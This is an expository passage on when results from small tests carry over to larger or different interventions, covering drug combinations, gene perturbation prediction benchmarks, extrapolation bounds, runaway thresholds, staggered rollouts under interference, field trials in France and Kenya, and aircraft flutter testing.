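An undo step that works after a small action may fail after a large one. A valve that closes easily against a weak flow could jam against a strong one, so the engineers need to repeat the undo test as they open the valve for longer. They should also check that the action can't disable something the undo step needs. For example, an administrator who changes a network's settings remotely may lose the connection needed to change them back.

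Before enlarging the action, the team should wait longer than the slowest known effect takes to appear, counting from the end of the action. After the earlier fialuridine trial, this would have meant waiting more than five months from the last dose. The team should keep an untreated comparison group in the study for the whole wait, to tell whether the action caused any late problems. Even then, the wait covers only delays that somebody knows about or has reason to suspect. If a drug accumulates in the body, the team should wait longer than its early side effects would suggest.

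People may also learn or adapt during a test, and their changed behaviour is part of the system's new state. Suppose a city makes its buses free for three months and then brings back the old fares. By then, some residents have sold their cars, and others are putting off buying tickets because they expect another free period. To find out whether the city has returned to its former state, researchers would need to measure car ownership and ticket sales before the trial and well after it, and compare the changes with those in a similar city that kept its fares.

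## When do results for tested interventions carry over to different ones?

After its small tests, a team usually wants to do something it hasn't tried, such as combining two tested actions, acting on a new target or repeating an action somewhere else. (Enlarging a tested action raises the separate problem of extrapolation.) The model's correct predictions for the tested actions are evidence about its prediction for the new one only if the new action shares something relevant with them, and the team has to say what that is.

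### A policy that responds to something hidden

Christiansen and colleagues prove that past data don't always determine a reliable prediction when any kind of intervention is allowed. Their example uses a hidden variable whose scale can't be inferred from the data.

Suppose engineers know that each notch on a dial raises a tank's pressure by 2 bar. An unlogged disturbance also raises the pressure and influences where the operators set the dial. A sensor responds to the disturbance, but nobody has used it yet and the engineers don't know its scale. It might read 1 or 10 when the disturbance adds 1 bar, and the logs would be the same in either case.

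Under a new policy, the operators set the dial to whatever the sensor reads. If the sensor reads 1, the dial adds 2 bar and the disturbance adds 1, so the pressure rises by 3 bar per notch. If it reads 10, the dial adds 20 bar and the disturbance adds 1, so the pressure rises by 2.1 bar per notch. The best rule for predicting pressure from the dial therefore depends on the sensor reading, which the logs don't contain.

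An engineer who assumes 3 bar per notch predicts a rise of 30 bar in the second case, but the true rise is 21 bar. This error grows without limit as the sensor scale increases. An engineer who uses the dial's own effect, 2 bar per notch, is wrong only by the 1 bar that the disturbance adds. In this construction, using the true causal effect is the only rule whose error stays bounded.

Two kinds of intervention avoid the problem. The operators can set the dial without regard to the disturbance, for instance by tossing a coin, or they can add a fixed amount to the setting they would otherwise have chosen. Christiansen and colleagues prove that past data are then enough if the dial's effect is known, the new settings stay within the range already seen, and the hidden disturbance adds to the dial's effect without changing it.

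Results from a randomised trial may not carry over to a policy that isn't random. A trial may measure a drug's average effect correctly, but if doctors then give the drug to patients with symptoms that the database doesn't record, the results among treated patients can differ from the trial's.

### New combinations

Suppose drug A lowers blood pressure by 10 points and drug B lowers it by 8. One model predicts a fall of 18 points when a patient takes both. Another predicts 12, because the drugs partly do the same job. Both models have the form

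fall = 10a + 8b + c·ab,

where a is 1 if the patient takes drug A and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for drug B. The additive model sets c to 0 and the other sets it to −6. In every single-drug test, either a or b is 0, so the last term disappears and both models pass. A third model with c = 12 would pass as well, and it predicts a fall of 30 points, which could make a patient faint.

Adding observational records to the single-action tests doesn't always help. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) shows this with an example that we can picture as two pumps. Pump 1 runs whenever the plant has power, and pump 2 runs only if pump 1 is running. In one plant, water flows only when both pumps run, while in the other, pump 2 is enough.

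If someone switches off pump 1, pump 2 stops too and no water flows in either plant. If someone switches on pump 2, both plants again behave the same, because pump 1 is already running whenever there is power. The plants behave differently only when someone switches pump 1 off and pump 2 on.

Kekić and colleagues prove that observational records and a separate experiment on each action are enough to predict the effect of combined actions if the outcome is a sum of separate contributions, one from each action. Each contribution can depend on its action in a complicated way and can have its own hidden confounder, but no action may change another's contribution. Each action must also cover the same range of values in all the data. With ten on/off actions, this means running ten experiments instead of testing all 1,024 combinations.

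The assumption can also hold between groups of actions. If drugs A and B might interact with each other but neither interacts with drug C, the team can test A and B together and C alone.

In simulations with five actions, this method came close to the accuracy of a model trained on joint experiments but needed more than ten times as much data. The data were synthetic, so the simulations don't show how often real effects add up. Kekić and colleagues warn that threats to wild species often reinforce each other, and that additive models have therefore underestimated the risk of extinction.

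### Knowing which actions interact

Results can carry over to different interventions even when effects don't add up, if the team knows which actions affect the same part of the system. *Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023) represents this knowledge with a factor model, in which the probability of each outcome is proportional to a product of terms, each of which depends on only some of the actions.

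Take a machine with three switches. Switches 1 and 2 affect one part, and switches 2 and 3 affect another:

p(x; s₁, s₂, s₃) ∝ f₁(x; s₁, s₂) · f₂(x; s₂, s₃).

Here x is the outcome, and each s is 1 if that switch is on and 0 if it is off. Turning on switch 1 changes only f₁, so it has the same proportional effect whether switch 3 is on or off. The team can therefore predict the result with all three switches on from three other combinations:

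p(x; 1,1,1) ∝ p(x; 1,1,0) · p(x; 0,1,1) / p(x; 0,1,0).

Suppose the outcome is whether a product passes inspection. With only switch 2 on, the odds of passing are 1 to 1. They rise to 3 to 1 if switch 1 is also on, and to 2 to 1 if switch 3 is on instead. The predicted odds with all three on are 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, or about 86%.

In general, the team tests every combination of the switches that share a term and leaves the others off. For ten switches in a row, each sharing a term only with its neighbours, this takes 20 tests instead of 1,024. The method allows for hidden variables and feedback loops, but if all the switches share one term, the team has to test every combination.

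The proof also assumes that the same outcomes are possible under every combination of switches. This assumption seriously limits the proof's use for safety, because it excludes any accident that can happen only when all three switches are on.

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested the method on two biological problems, a network of signalling proteins and a set of *E. coli* genes. The available data didn't include the joint interventions they needed, so they used fitted simulators to supply the true answers. Factor models and models based on a one-way causal diagram each did better when the simulator had the same form as the model. A general-purpose algorithm with no structural knowledge did surprisingly well on the bacterial data, where it behaved almost exactly like linear regression. It was harder to predict new combinations without structural knowledge on the protein data, where effects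 were less additive.

### New places and new targets

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability covers when results from one population can be used in another. Researchers draw a causal diagram and mark the parts that may differ between the populations. They then use a set of rules called the do-calculus to check whether the available data determine the effect in the new population. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues note that these rules are complete if each intervention sets individual variables, so researchers can use them to derive a formula for the effect whenever the diagram allows one.

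In the simplest case, the populations differ only in the mix of some recorded characteristic z, such as age. The formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z),

where the star marks the new population. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points in younger patients and by 6 in older ones. In the trial's city, half the patients are older, so the average is 9. In a second city, 80% are older, and the predicted average is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2.

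The calculation assumes that patients of the same age group respond alike in both cities. The reason the populations differ also matters. Suppose patients in the second city have higher recorded blood pressure before treatment only because the clinics' cuffs read too high. Adjusting for the recorded pressure would change the prediction even though the patients are the same.

For a new drug, the team may not know which parts of the system the drug changes, and most causal models can't make a prediction without this information. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (Schneider, Lorch and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn it from earlier experiments by linking a drug's known properties to its likely targets. In the paper's out-of-distribution tests on synthetic data, the predictions were about as accurate as those of models with no causal structure. On real cells,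 the paper reports good predictions for new doses, but these are probably easier to make than predictions for an unfamiliar drug.

### What happened when researchers tried this with genes

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of chosen genes in a cell, which they call a perturbation, and then measure how thousands of other genes respond. There are far too many pairs of genes to test them all, so researchers have built models to predict the effects of perturbing untested pairs. Laboratories have measured many of these responses, so researchers can check whether the predictions carry over.

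*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which are trained on data from very large numbers of cells before researchers adapt them to a task. The test used data from a line of human cancer cells in which biologists had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of activating the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

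All seven models had substantially larger errors than an additive rule that sums the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale and uses no data on pairs.

The additive rule had the best average score because most responses were close to additive. But across the 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 responses, about 4% of the total, that differed from the sum by more than noise would explain. The additive rule misses all of these interactions by definition, so its average score doesn't show that addition is a safe way to predict combinations.

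The deep-learning models were no better at finding the interactions than a rule that predicts no change from untreated cells. They rarely predicted that two genes would have a stronger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, which is the kind of interaction that makes the patient faint in the blood-pressure example. When they did predict one, they were usually wrong.

The results were similar for single genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat a linear model, or even the average response to the perturbations in the training data. The most accurate method was a linear model pretrained on perturbations in another cell line. Training on other interventions improved predictions more than the foundation models' training on large collections of cell data did. The comparison used only four data sets, all from cancer cell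 lines.

Earlier evaluations were more favourable, partly because they used weaker comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, compared that model's single-gene predictions with those of a no-change rule, a network-based method and another deep-learning model, CPA. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, CPA was not designed to predict unseen perturbations.

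High scores can also reflect something that all the experiments share. Suppose every patient in a set of drug trials also rests in bed, which lowers blood pressure by 5 points. A model that predicts a 5-point fall for every new drug will look partly right, though it contains no information about the drugs. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) found such shared shifts in ten gene data sets. In one, 46% of perturbed cells were in a particular phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of untreated cells. Simple averages matched or beat the more complex models on most measures.

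### Replies and later results

A 2025 preprint, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argues that the scoring is at fault because common measures, including mean squared error, often fail to separate good predictions from uninformative ones. On measures that did separate them, deep-learning models beat the average, no-change and linear rules across 14 data sets, and in some cases also beat the additive rule for pairs.

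*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In about 40% of the cases it examined, a simple rule captured nearly everything that could be predicted. In about 30%, simple rules did poorly. Deep-learning models better predicted which genes would respond in those cases and in which direction, but they still didn't predict the size of the response. Averaging over all cases hides this improvement because the easy cases dominate most test sets.

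This is encouraging for choosing the next experiment, since a model that picks out the right genes can save a lot of laboratory work. It is less useful for deciding whether a combination is safe, because safety usually depends on the size of the effect.

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty with new chemical compounds. Two models predicted the direction of a gene's response correctly about 81% of the time, but their predicted responses were on average less than 30% of the true size. A third model got the overall size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time.

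Mao and colleagues measured how much better models predict the effects of intervening on a pair of genes when the individual genes have appeared in training. Among the genes with the largest responses, the models predicted the wrong direction about 36% of the time when neither gene of the pair had appeared in training, 29% when one had, and 23% when both had. Even when both had, fewer than a fifth of the 50 genes that each model ranked as most affected were among the actual top 50.

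*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 13 methods and 25 data sets. Additive and linear rules often did best on gene pairs when the training data included at least one of the two genes. Foundation models tended to underestimate effects that were stronger in combination. PerturbNet was clearly better than the other methods at identifying which genes respond to a perturbation, but no method worked consistently on new cell types.

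Newer models have improved some scores but don't consistently beat simple rules. *OCCAM* (2026), which predicts responses in new cell lines, came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 when simple rules were included. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a simple linear rule beat every deep-learning variant tested on one widely used data set. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) reports that researchers still don't agree on which kind of model works best.

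### Which assumptions can another small test check?

The most direct way to check additivity is to give patients both drugs together. Suppose the change in blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the single-drug effects are already well known. Distinguishing a combined fall of 18 points from one of 12 then takes about 44 patients on both drugs and 44 on neither, by the rule n ≈ 16σ²/δ².

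A cautious team would start with lower doses, but the interaction may shrink faster than the doses do. If it is proportional to the product of the two doses, cutting each dose to a tenth reduces it from 6 points to 0.06, and the test needs about 444,000 patients per group. A joint test at very low doses can therefore catch a sudden bad reaction, but it can't realistically confirm that the effects are additive at full dose.

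Each joint test also covers only the drugs in it. Ten drugs form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and three drugs can interact even if every pair among them is additive.

The team can check a factor model by testing a combination that it predicts but they haven't tried. For the machine with three switches, the six required tests also let the model predict the result with switches 1 and 3 on and switch 2 off. If that prediction fails, switches 1 and 3 interact and the model is wrong. If it succeeds, the team has more reason to trust the prediction for all three switches on, although switches 1 and 3 might still interact when switch 2 is on.

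Researchers can check whether a drug's effect carries over to the second city by running a small randomised trial there and comparing the results with the prediction for each age group. The overall average is a weaker check because it can match its prediction even when the predictions for both groups are wrong. For example, effects of 8 points in younger patients and 7 in older ones would also average the predicted 7.2.

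The trial should include the cases where transfer is most likely to fail. When Mao and colleagues tested models on cell lines chosen to be unlike the training lines, the overlap between the models' predictions and the 50 most affected genes was 21% lower than on randomly chosen lines. The overall correlation fell by only 3%, so a team that checked only correlation would have missed most of the problem.

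Similarity between cells before treatment is an imperfect guide to whether results will carry over. Li and colleagues found good transfer between very different cells that shared an immune response, and poor transfer in another data set where the cells looked alike. Whether the new cells respond in the same way is a better guide, and researchers can check this by first trying a few well-understood perturbations in them.

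If people will choose when to intervene, the team can test how they choose. For example, it can randomly select a few clinics where doctors prescribe the drug as they would after a full launch, and compare all the patients there with those at other clinics. This tests the policy the team plans to adopt, including any decisions doctors base on things they notice but don't record.

The assumption that a combination produces no new kind of outcome is much harder to check. By the rule of three, a joint trial with no severe reactions is still consistent with a rare one, and the single-drug trials can't rule it out unless the team assumes the drugs don't interact.

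## How far can a measured effect be extrapolated to a larger intervention?

A small test measures a slope, which is how much the outcome changes per unit of action near the sizes tested. To predict the effect of a larger action, a team usually assumes the slope stays the same, as the tank's engineers do when they multiply the fall from a brief opening by ten. The small test can't show whether that assumption holds for the larger action.

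### The error of a straight line

Let f(x) be the effect of an action of size x, with no effect at size zero. The initial slope is f′(0), so the straight line predicts f′(0)·X for an action of size X. The error depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. If the curvature never exceeds M in either direction between zero and X, then

|f(X) − f′(0)·X| ≤ ½MX².

At size x, the slope can differ from the initial slope by at most Mx. From zero to X, these differences add up to at most ½MX², the area of a triangle with base X and height MX.

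For the tank, let a full opening of the valve have size 1. The plan is to open the valve fully at 6 bar, which is predicted to lower the pressure by 3 bar. The pressure could fall by 1 bar more than that before equipment downstream failed. The bound guarantees that the error stays within this margin if M is 2 or less. The slope then starts at 3 bar per full opening and never exceeds 5.

At a tenth of full size, a curvature of 2 changes the fall in pressure by at most 0.01 bar, which a gauge accurate to only 0.1 bar can't detect. At full size, the same curvature can change the fall by 1 bar, because its effect grows with the square of the size. When the engineers multiply the reading by ten, the gauge's error also grows to 1 bar, which is as large as the whole margin.

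A better gauge would help with the second problem but not the first, because M has to cover intervention sizes that nobody has tested. Suppose the pressure in one tank falls in proportion to the opening time. Another tank behaves the same way, except that an opening longer than half the full time also shakes a worn drain valve loose, which adds 8(x − ½)² bar to the fall.

| Size of opening | Fall, first tank | Fall, second tank |
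|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 bar | 0.3 bar |
| 0.5 | 1.5 bar | 1.5 bar |
| 0.7 | 2.1 bar | 2.42 bar |
| 1 | 3 bar | 5 bar |

No test up to half size can distinguish these tanks, even with a perfect gauge, and a full opening breaks the equipment in the second. M, like L (the limit on the slope in safe exploration), has to come from other knowledge, such as an inspection of the drain valve.

Sometimes knowing which way the curve bends is enough. Gas flows out more slowly as the pressure in a tank drops, so each extra second the valve is open should lower the pressure by less than the one before, if nothing else affects the pressure. A straight-line extrapolation from a short opening then overestimates the fall. That error is on the safe side here, but it would be unsafe if the engineers were relying on the valve to relieve a dangerous pressure.

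Taking smaller steps also reduces the error. If the engineers increase the opening by 0.1 each time and predict that the next step will lower the pressure by as much as the last one did, the error of each prediction is at most M times the square of the step, or 0.02 bar when M = 2. In the second tank they would notice the bend by an opening of 0.7, when the pressure has fallen 0.32 bar more than a straight line predicts but is still about 3.6 bar.

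### Thresholds

Small steps help much less if the effect jumps. A bridge may carry every load up to its limit and then collapse, and tests below the limit may give the same results whether the limit is just ahead or far away. The error bound does not apply across a jump, because the curvature there is unbounded.

Passing small tests is only weak evidence that there is no threshold. Suppose the engineers think there is a 20% chance that a seal will suddenly tear at some opening size between zero and full, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The chance that a full opening will tear the seal is still 18% after a safe test at a tenth of full size, and 11% after one at half size.

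A threshold can also arise because two quantities grow at different rates. For example, a chemical reaction that releases 50 watts of heat per litre stays cool in a one-litre vessel whose walls can carry away up to 200 watts. If every side of the vessel becomes ten times as long, its volume grows a thousandfold but its surface only a hundredfold, so the reaction releases 50,000 watts and the walls can carry away only 20,000.

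When the sides are four times as long as those of a one-litre vessel, the vessel holds 64 litres and the reaction releases heat exactly as fast as the walls can remove it. In a smaller vessel the walls can remove all the heat, but in a larger one the mixture heats up. Most reactions go faster when they are hotter and so release heat faster, which may make the temperature rise uncontrollably.

A laboratory flask loses heat easily through its walls, so small-scale chemistry tends to hide the build-up of heat. Industrial reactors need active cooling to be safe. In December 2007, a reactor explosion at T2 Laboratories, a fuel-additive maker in Jacksonville, Florida, killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that insufficient cooling had let the reaction run away. This was the company's 175th batch, but the earlier full-size batches had not tested the effect of heat build-up either,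 unless the cooling failed during one of them.

### When people affect one another

An intervention on people can grow by treating more people at the same dose. If each person's outcome depended only on their own treatment, the average effect in a random sample would also be the average effect of treating everyone. This no longer holds under interference, when treating one person affects the outcomes of others.

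Suppose a town has 100 job-seekers and 44 vacancies, and coached job-seekers are twice as likely as uncoached ones to get a job. If a charity coaches 10 people chosen at random, 8 of them find work, compared with 36 of the other 90. The measured effect is 40 percentage points (80% against 40%). But if the charity coaches all 100, there are still only 44 jobs, so coaching everyone has no effect on the number of people who find work.

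The comparison in this trial went wrong, even though the randomisation worked, because the coached people took some of the jobs that the uncoached people would have had. If nobody had been coached, 44% of the uncoached group would have found work. Coaching lowered that figure by only 4 percentage points because the trial was small.

The relevant quantity for a full launch is the total treatment effect, the difference in average outcome between treating everyone and treating no one. In this example, a team could have seen the problem by looking at the whole town, where 44% of all job-seekers are in work whether none or a tenth of them are coached.

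### Estimating the full effect from a partial rollout

The average outcome for the whole population usually changes as more people receive the treatment, so the team has to estimate what it will be when everyone is treated. In a staggered rollout, the team treats a growing random share of people and measures everyone's outcome at each stage. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) gives the example of LinkedIn, which might expand a new feature to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of users over five days. Companies already stagger rollouts for safety, and the measurements at each stage can also help predict the effect of a full launch.

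The method requires an assumption about how people affect each other. Suppose a new messaging feature changes how long people spend on a platform. Each person's time depends on whether they have the feature, on which of their contacts have it, and on extra effects when two particular people both have it. If each person receives the feature independently with probability p, a given person has it with probability p and a given pair both have it with probability p². Averaged over everyone, the expected time is therefore

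F(p) = a + bp + cp².

All those separate effects add up to the three numbers a, b and c, so nobody needs to know who is connected to whom. If groups of three people also have joint effects, the polynomial gains a p³ term, and in general its degree is the size of the largest group with a joint effect of its own. Cortez and colleagues prove that a polynomial of known degree needs as many treatment stages as its degree, plus a measurement before treatment starts, and that the resulting estimate of the total effect is right on average.

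For degree 2, the team can measure F at 0, 10% and 20% and calculate F at 100%:

F(1) = 36·F(0) − 80·F(0.1) + 45·F(0.2).

Suppose the averages are 50, 51.1 and 52.4 minutes a day. The formula gives 1,800 − 4,088 + 2,358 = 70 minutes, a gain of 20. A straight line through the first and last measurements would give 62 minutes, because it leaves out the extra benefit that comes when both members of a pair have the feature.

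The large weights make this forecast fragile. If the middle average comes out at 51.0 instead of 51.1, the forecast rises from 70 to 78 minutes. When the three averages have independent random errors of equal size, the error in the forecast is larger by a factor of

√(36² + 80² + 45²) ≈ 99.

The team would need nearly 10,000 times as many measurements to reduce the forecast's error to that of a single average. Subtracting F(0) to get the effect changes the first weight to 35 and hardly affects the noise.

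Measuring the effect of larger interventions before extrapolating greatly reduces the forecast's error. With measurements at 0, 25% and 50%, the weights for predicting the full launch are 3, −8 and 6, and the error grows about 10-fold. Predicting less far ahead also reduces the error. With measurements at 0, 10% and 20%, the weights for predicting the result at 30% are 1, −3 and 3, and the error grows only about 4-fold. A team can therefore make a useful forecast of the next stage long before it can forecast the full launch.

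Higher degrees give much higher variance. If the stages are evenly spaced and the final stage treats a share p of the population, the variance grows roughly in proportion to (d/p)²ᵈ, where d is the degree. At a share of 20%, this factor is 25 for degree 1, 10,000 for degree 2 and over 11 million for degree 3.

### Choosing the degree

The team has to know the degree of the true curve, and the early stages may not reveal it. Suppose the curve for the messaging feature also contains a term 20p³, because some groups of three use it together. At 10% and 20% this term adds only 0.02 and 0.16 minutes, which is easy to overlook in noisy data. At 100% it adds 20 minutes. The degree-2 formula accounts for only 5.6 of them, so the forecast is 14.4 minutes too low.

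Choosing a high polynomial degree as a precaution makes the estimate noisy again. Cortez and colleagues recommend erring towards a lower degree when the degree is unknown. That is sensible for getting a stable estimate but less so for ruling out harm, because a low-degree polynomial leaves out harmful effects that occur only when several people are treated at once.

The assumption generally excludes thresholds as well. If a person switches to a new app only once all twelve of their contacts have it, the polynomial must have a degree of at least 12. Saturation, where extra treated contacts stop making a difference, causes the same problem. Cortez and colleagues acknowledge both limitations but argue that the average over a large population may still change smoothly with the share treated. That seems plausible if people have different thresholds, but not if they share one, such as the traffic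 level at which a server fails.

If the team starts with volunteers or the most suitable people, the formula no longer applies, because the people in the early stages differ from those in the later ones. Each stage must also last long enough for its effects to appear. The method assumes that the effects do not change over time, although the team can correct for a general trend if enough people remain unaffected by the treatment.

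Cortez and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks without measurement noise. Its estimates were correct on average, while a simple comparison of treated and untreated people remained biased however large the population was. The simulated outcomes followed a polynomial and the method was given its degree, so these tests show how it performs when its main assumption holds.

### Treating a few groups heavily

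Extrapolating from a small share of the population to the whole adds noise. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2025) describes a design that reduces this noise by concentrating the treatment on part of the population.

Suppose the team may treat only 10% of people. If it treats 5% and then 10% in a one-stage rollout, the error in a degree-2 estimate is about 440 times the error in each average. In the two-stage design, the team first picks a fifth of the population, then treats 25% and later 50% of that fifth, which is still 5% and then 10% of everyone. It estimates the effect using the smaller weights for 25% and 50%, then multiplies the result by five to account for the people it left out. This reduces the error to about 51 times the error in each average.

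But this design biases the estimate. Someone in the chosen fifth may have most of their contacts outside it, and those contacts stay untreated throughout, so the estimate leaves out part of the effect that people have on one another. If all the effects are positive, the estimate is too low. The team can reduce this bias by choosing whole groups of people who mostly interact with each other, such as villages.

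Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated outcomes on several networks, including a real network of products that Amazon customers bought together. The two-stage design made little difference with a polynomial of degree 1 or 2, but a large difference with degree 3 and a tenth of the products treated.

| Design | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One-stage rollout | 38 |
| Two-stage, products chosen individually at random | 0.32 |
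| Two-stage, groups based on product features | 0.22 |
| Two-stage, groups based on the network itself | 0.024 |

Grouping products by their features cut about five times as many connections as grouping them by the network, which helps explain the gap between the last two rows. A team that knows nothing about the network can still remove most of the error by using the second design.

In the most accurate design, the team treated every product in the selected groups, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from a small treated share to a large one. It instead has to assume that these groups resemble the rest, as it would when applying results from one place to another. People who interact mostly with each other also tend to be alike, so a few such groups may represent the population poorly.

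### France: the jobs that other people lost

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a large trial in France that used local labour markets as the groups. In the programme it studied, private agencies helped young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. Each participant had a personal adviser and was supposed to meet them every week. The agency received its full fee only if the participant found a lasting job and was still employed six months later.

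The trial covered 235 areas, each served by one public employment office. The researchers sorted them into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned one area to each of five levels, offering the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job-seekers. They then randomly chose which job-seekers in each area would receive the offer. The areas with no programme show what happens to job-seekers when nobody nearby is receiving extra help, which an ordinary trial cannot measure.

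The table shows results after eight months for people who did not report having a job at the start. The differences are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Fixed-term job of six months or more | Any long-term job |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with others in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Not offered help, compared with areas without the programme | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| Offered help, compared with areas without the programme | +1.0 | +0.4 |

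An ordinary trial would have reported only the first row. According to the second row, much of that apparent gain came from worse results in its comparison group. The size of this displacement is uncertain, because the loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level and the loss of 1.3 points is not significant. But the gains in the third row are not significant either. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost, and that even the gains to the people it helped were temporary.

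The researchers explain the displacement by a shortage of vacancies. If employers created new jobs as quickly as people improved their job searches, nobody would lose out. In the short run they may not, and then searching better mostly moves one person ahead of another. The results fit this explanation fairly well. Displacement was greatest in areas of high unemployment after the recession began, and among graduates who competed mainly with other graduates. It was clear among men but not among women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

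In a small trial, this mechanism still operates, but its effect on each person is too small to notice, as in the town with 44 vacancies. Even the French trial could not establish how displacement grows with the share of people treated. On average, only 19% of young job-seekers were eligible, so raising the share of eligible people offered help from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job-seekers offered help by only 9.5 percentage points. Many people also turned the offer down.

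Even in the areas labelled 100%, the programme was far from covering every job-seeker. Someone planning to cover them all would have to extrapolate beyond every level of coverage in the trial, and the trial did not establish how the effect changes with coverage.

### Kenya: a different organisation and a political reaction

Expanding a programme often changes who runs it. A charity can manage a few dozen schools closely, but only a government can reach a whole country.

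The Kenyan government planned to hire teachers on short contracts, outside the permanent civil service. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that such teachers raised test scores. One likely reason is that a school could decline to renew a badly performing teacher's contract. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether the effect would persist when the government ran the program.

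Researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three equal groups. The first group got no extra teacher. In the second, World Vision Kenya, part of an international charity, ran a programme that gave each school money for one contract teacher. In the third, the education ministry ran the same programme with the same contracts. The trial lasted 17 months.

Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations under the charity, enough to move an average pupil ahead of roughly 57% of their peers. The estimated rise under the government was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

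These figures adjust for the schools' test scores before the trial, when pupils in the government group scored somewhat higher, apparently by chance. Without the adjustment, the estimates are 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the government, and the difference between them isn't significant. Bold and colleagues found no serious errors in the randomisation or the tests, and they give good reasons for preferring the adjusted results. Still, because the result depends so much on the adjustment, the case is weaker evidence than its fame might suggest.

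Some of the gap probably came from how the ministry ran the programme. Its teachers waited three months on average to be paid, compared with about two under the charity, and its schools were less likely to receive a monitoring visit. These problems could also have arisen in a small government programme.

The other likely cause was a reaction to the size of the reform. In October 2010, four months after the trial's teachers started work, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union went to court and called a strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give those teachers permanent jobs. The agreement did not cover teachers in the trial, but 38% of the trial's government teachers felt that the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's teachers. A teacher who expects a permanent job whatever happens has less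 reason to worry about contract renewal.

Bold and colleagues estimate that this reaction accounts for about half of the gap. Among government schools, results were worse where the contract teacher had contact with the union or worked alongside one of the 18,000 teachers. The estimate is only suggestive, because this contact wasn't random and those schools may have differed in other ways.

A staggered rollout in a few dozen schools would not have predicted the union's reaction, because the union was responding to a national plan and probably had little reason to fight a small pilot. In terms of the polynomial, the curve itself changed when the government announced the plan.

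The government also expanded a different version of the programme from the one that had worked best. In the trial, some schools trained parents and staff on the school committee to supervise the new teacher. The best results in the government part of the trial came from combining this training with higher pay and central hiring, and test scores rose by about 0.53 standard deviations. That estimate comes from only four schools, so it may be far too high. But the national programme left out the training, and the version closest to it in the government part of the trial showed no gain.

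The researchers could detect these problems because the ministry that would run the national programme also ran a third of the schools in the experiment. If the charity had run them all, the researchers would have reported a gain of 0.18 with no sign that it depended on who ran the schools. The ministry's results might also have looked considerably better if the trial had ended before the national hiring began, because its teachers would have worked without the prospect of permanent jobs.

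## How do aviation, nuclear power and drug trials decide when to take the next step?

A team that enlarges an intervention in stages needs a rule for when to continue. Aircraft testers increase speed, reactor operators increase power, and doctors increase the dose of a new drug in steps. All three compare the results of each step with a prediction before taking the next, but accidents in their fields show when this comparison is not enough.

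### Raising the speed of an aircraft

Air flowing past a wing normally damps its vibrations. Above a certain speed it can amplify them instead, sometimes until the wing breaks. Engineers call this flutter. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) reports that it has occurred on home-built aircraft at only 55 miles an hour.

The damping ratio, ζ, describes how quickly a vibration dies away. Each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times as large as the one before, so if ζ is 0.02, each swing is about 12% smaller than the last. If ζ is 0, the swings stay the same size, and if it is negative, they grow. The flutter speed is the speed at which the damping of some vibration, such as the bending or twisting of a wing, falls to zero.

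In the early years of aviation, pilots flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it was stable. In 1935 a German engineer, Von Schlippe, introduced a more careful method, which was to shake the aircraft at progressively higher speeds and plot the size of its response, which rises steeply near flutter. German testers used this method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed during a test. According to Kehoe, the probable causes were equipment that shook the aircraft too weakly and instruments that recorded its response poorly.

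Modern tests follow the same plan. The pilot holds a steady speed, a device shakes the aircraft, and engineers on the ground estimate the damping. They plot damping against speed and extrapolate to the next planned speed, and the test director decides whether to go on. This takes many test points; the F-14 fighter needed 489 shaker runs.

US rules require airliners to be free from flutter up to 15% beyond the design dive speed. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), calls for flight tests only up to the dive speed, so evidence for the last 15% comes mainly from calculations. Engineers check these calculations against ground vibration tests, wind-tunnel models and the flight tests.

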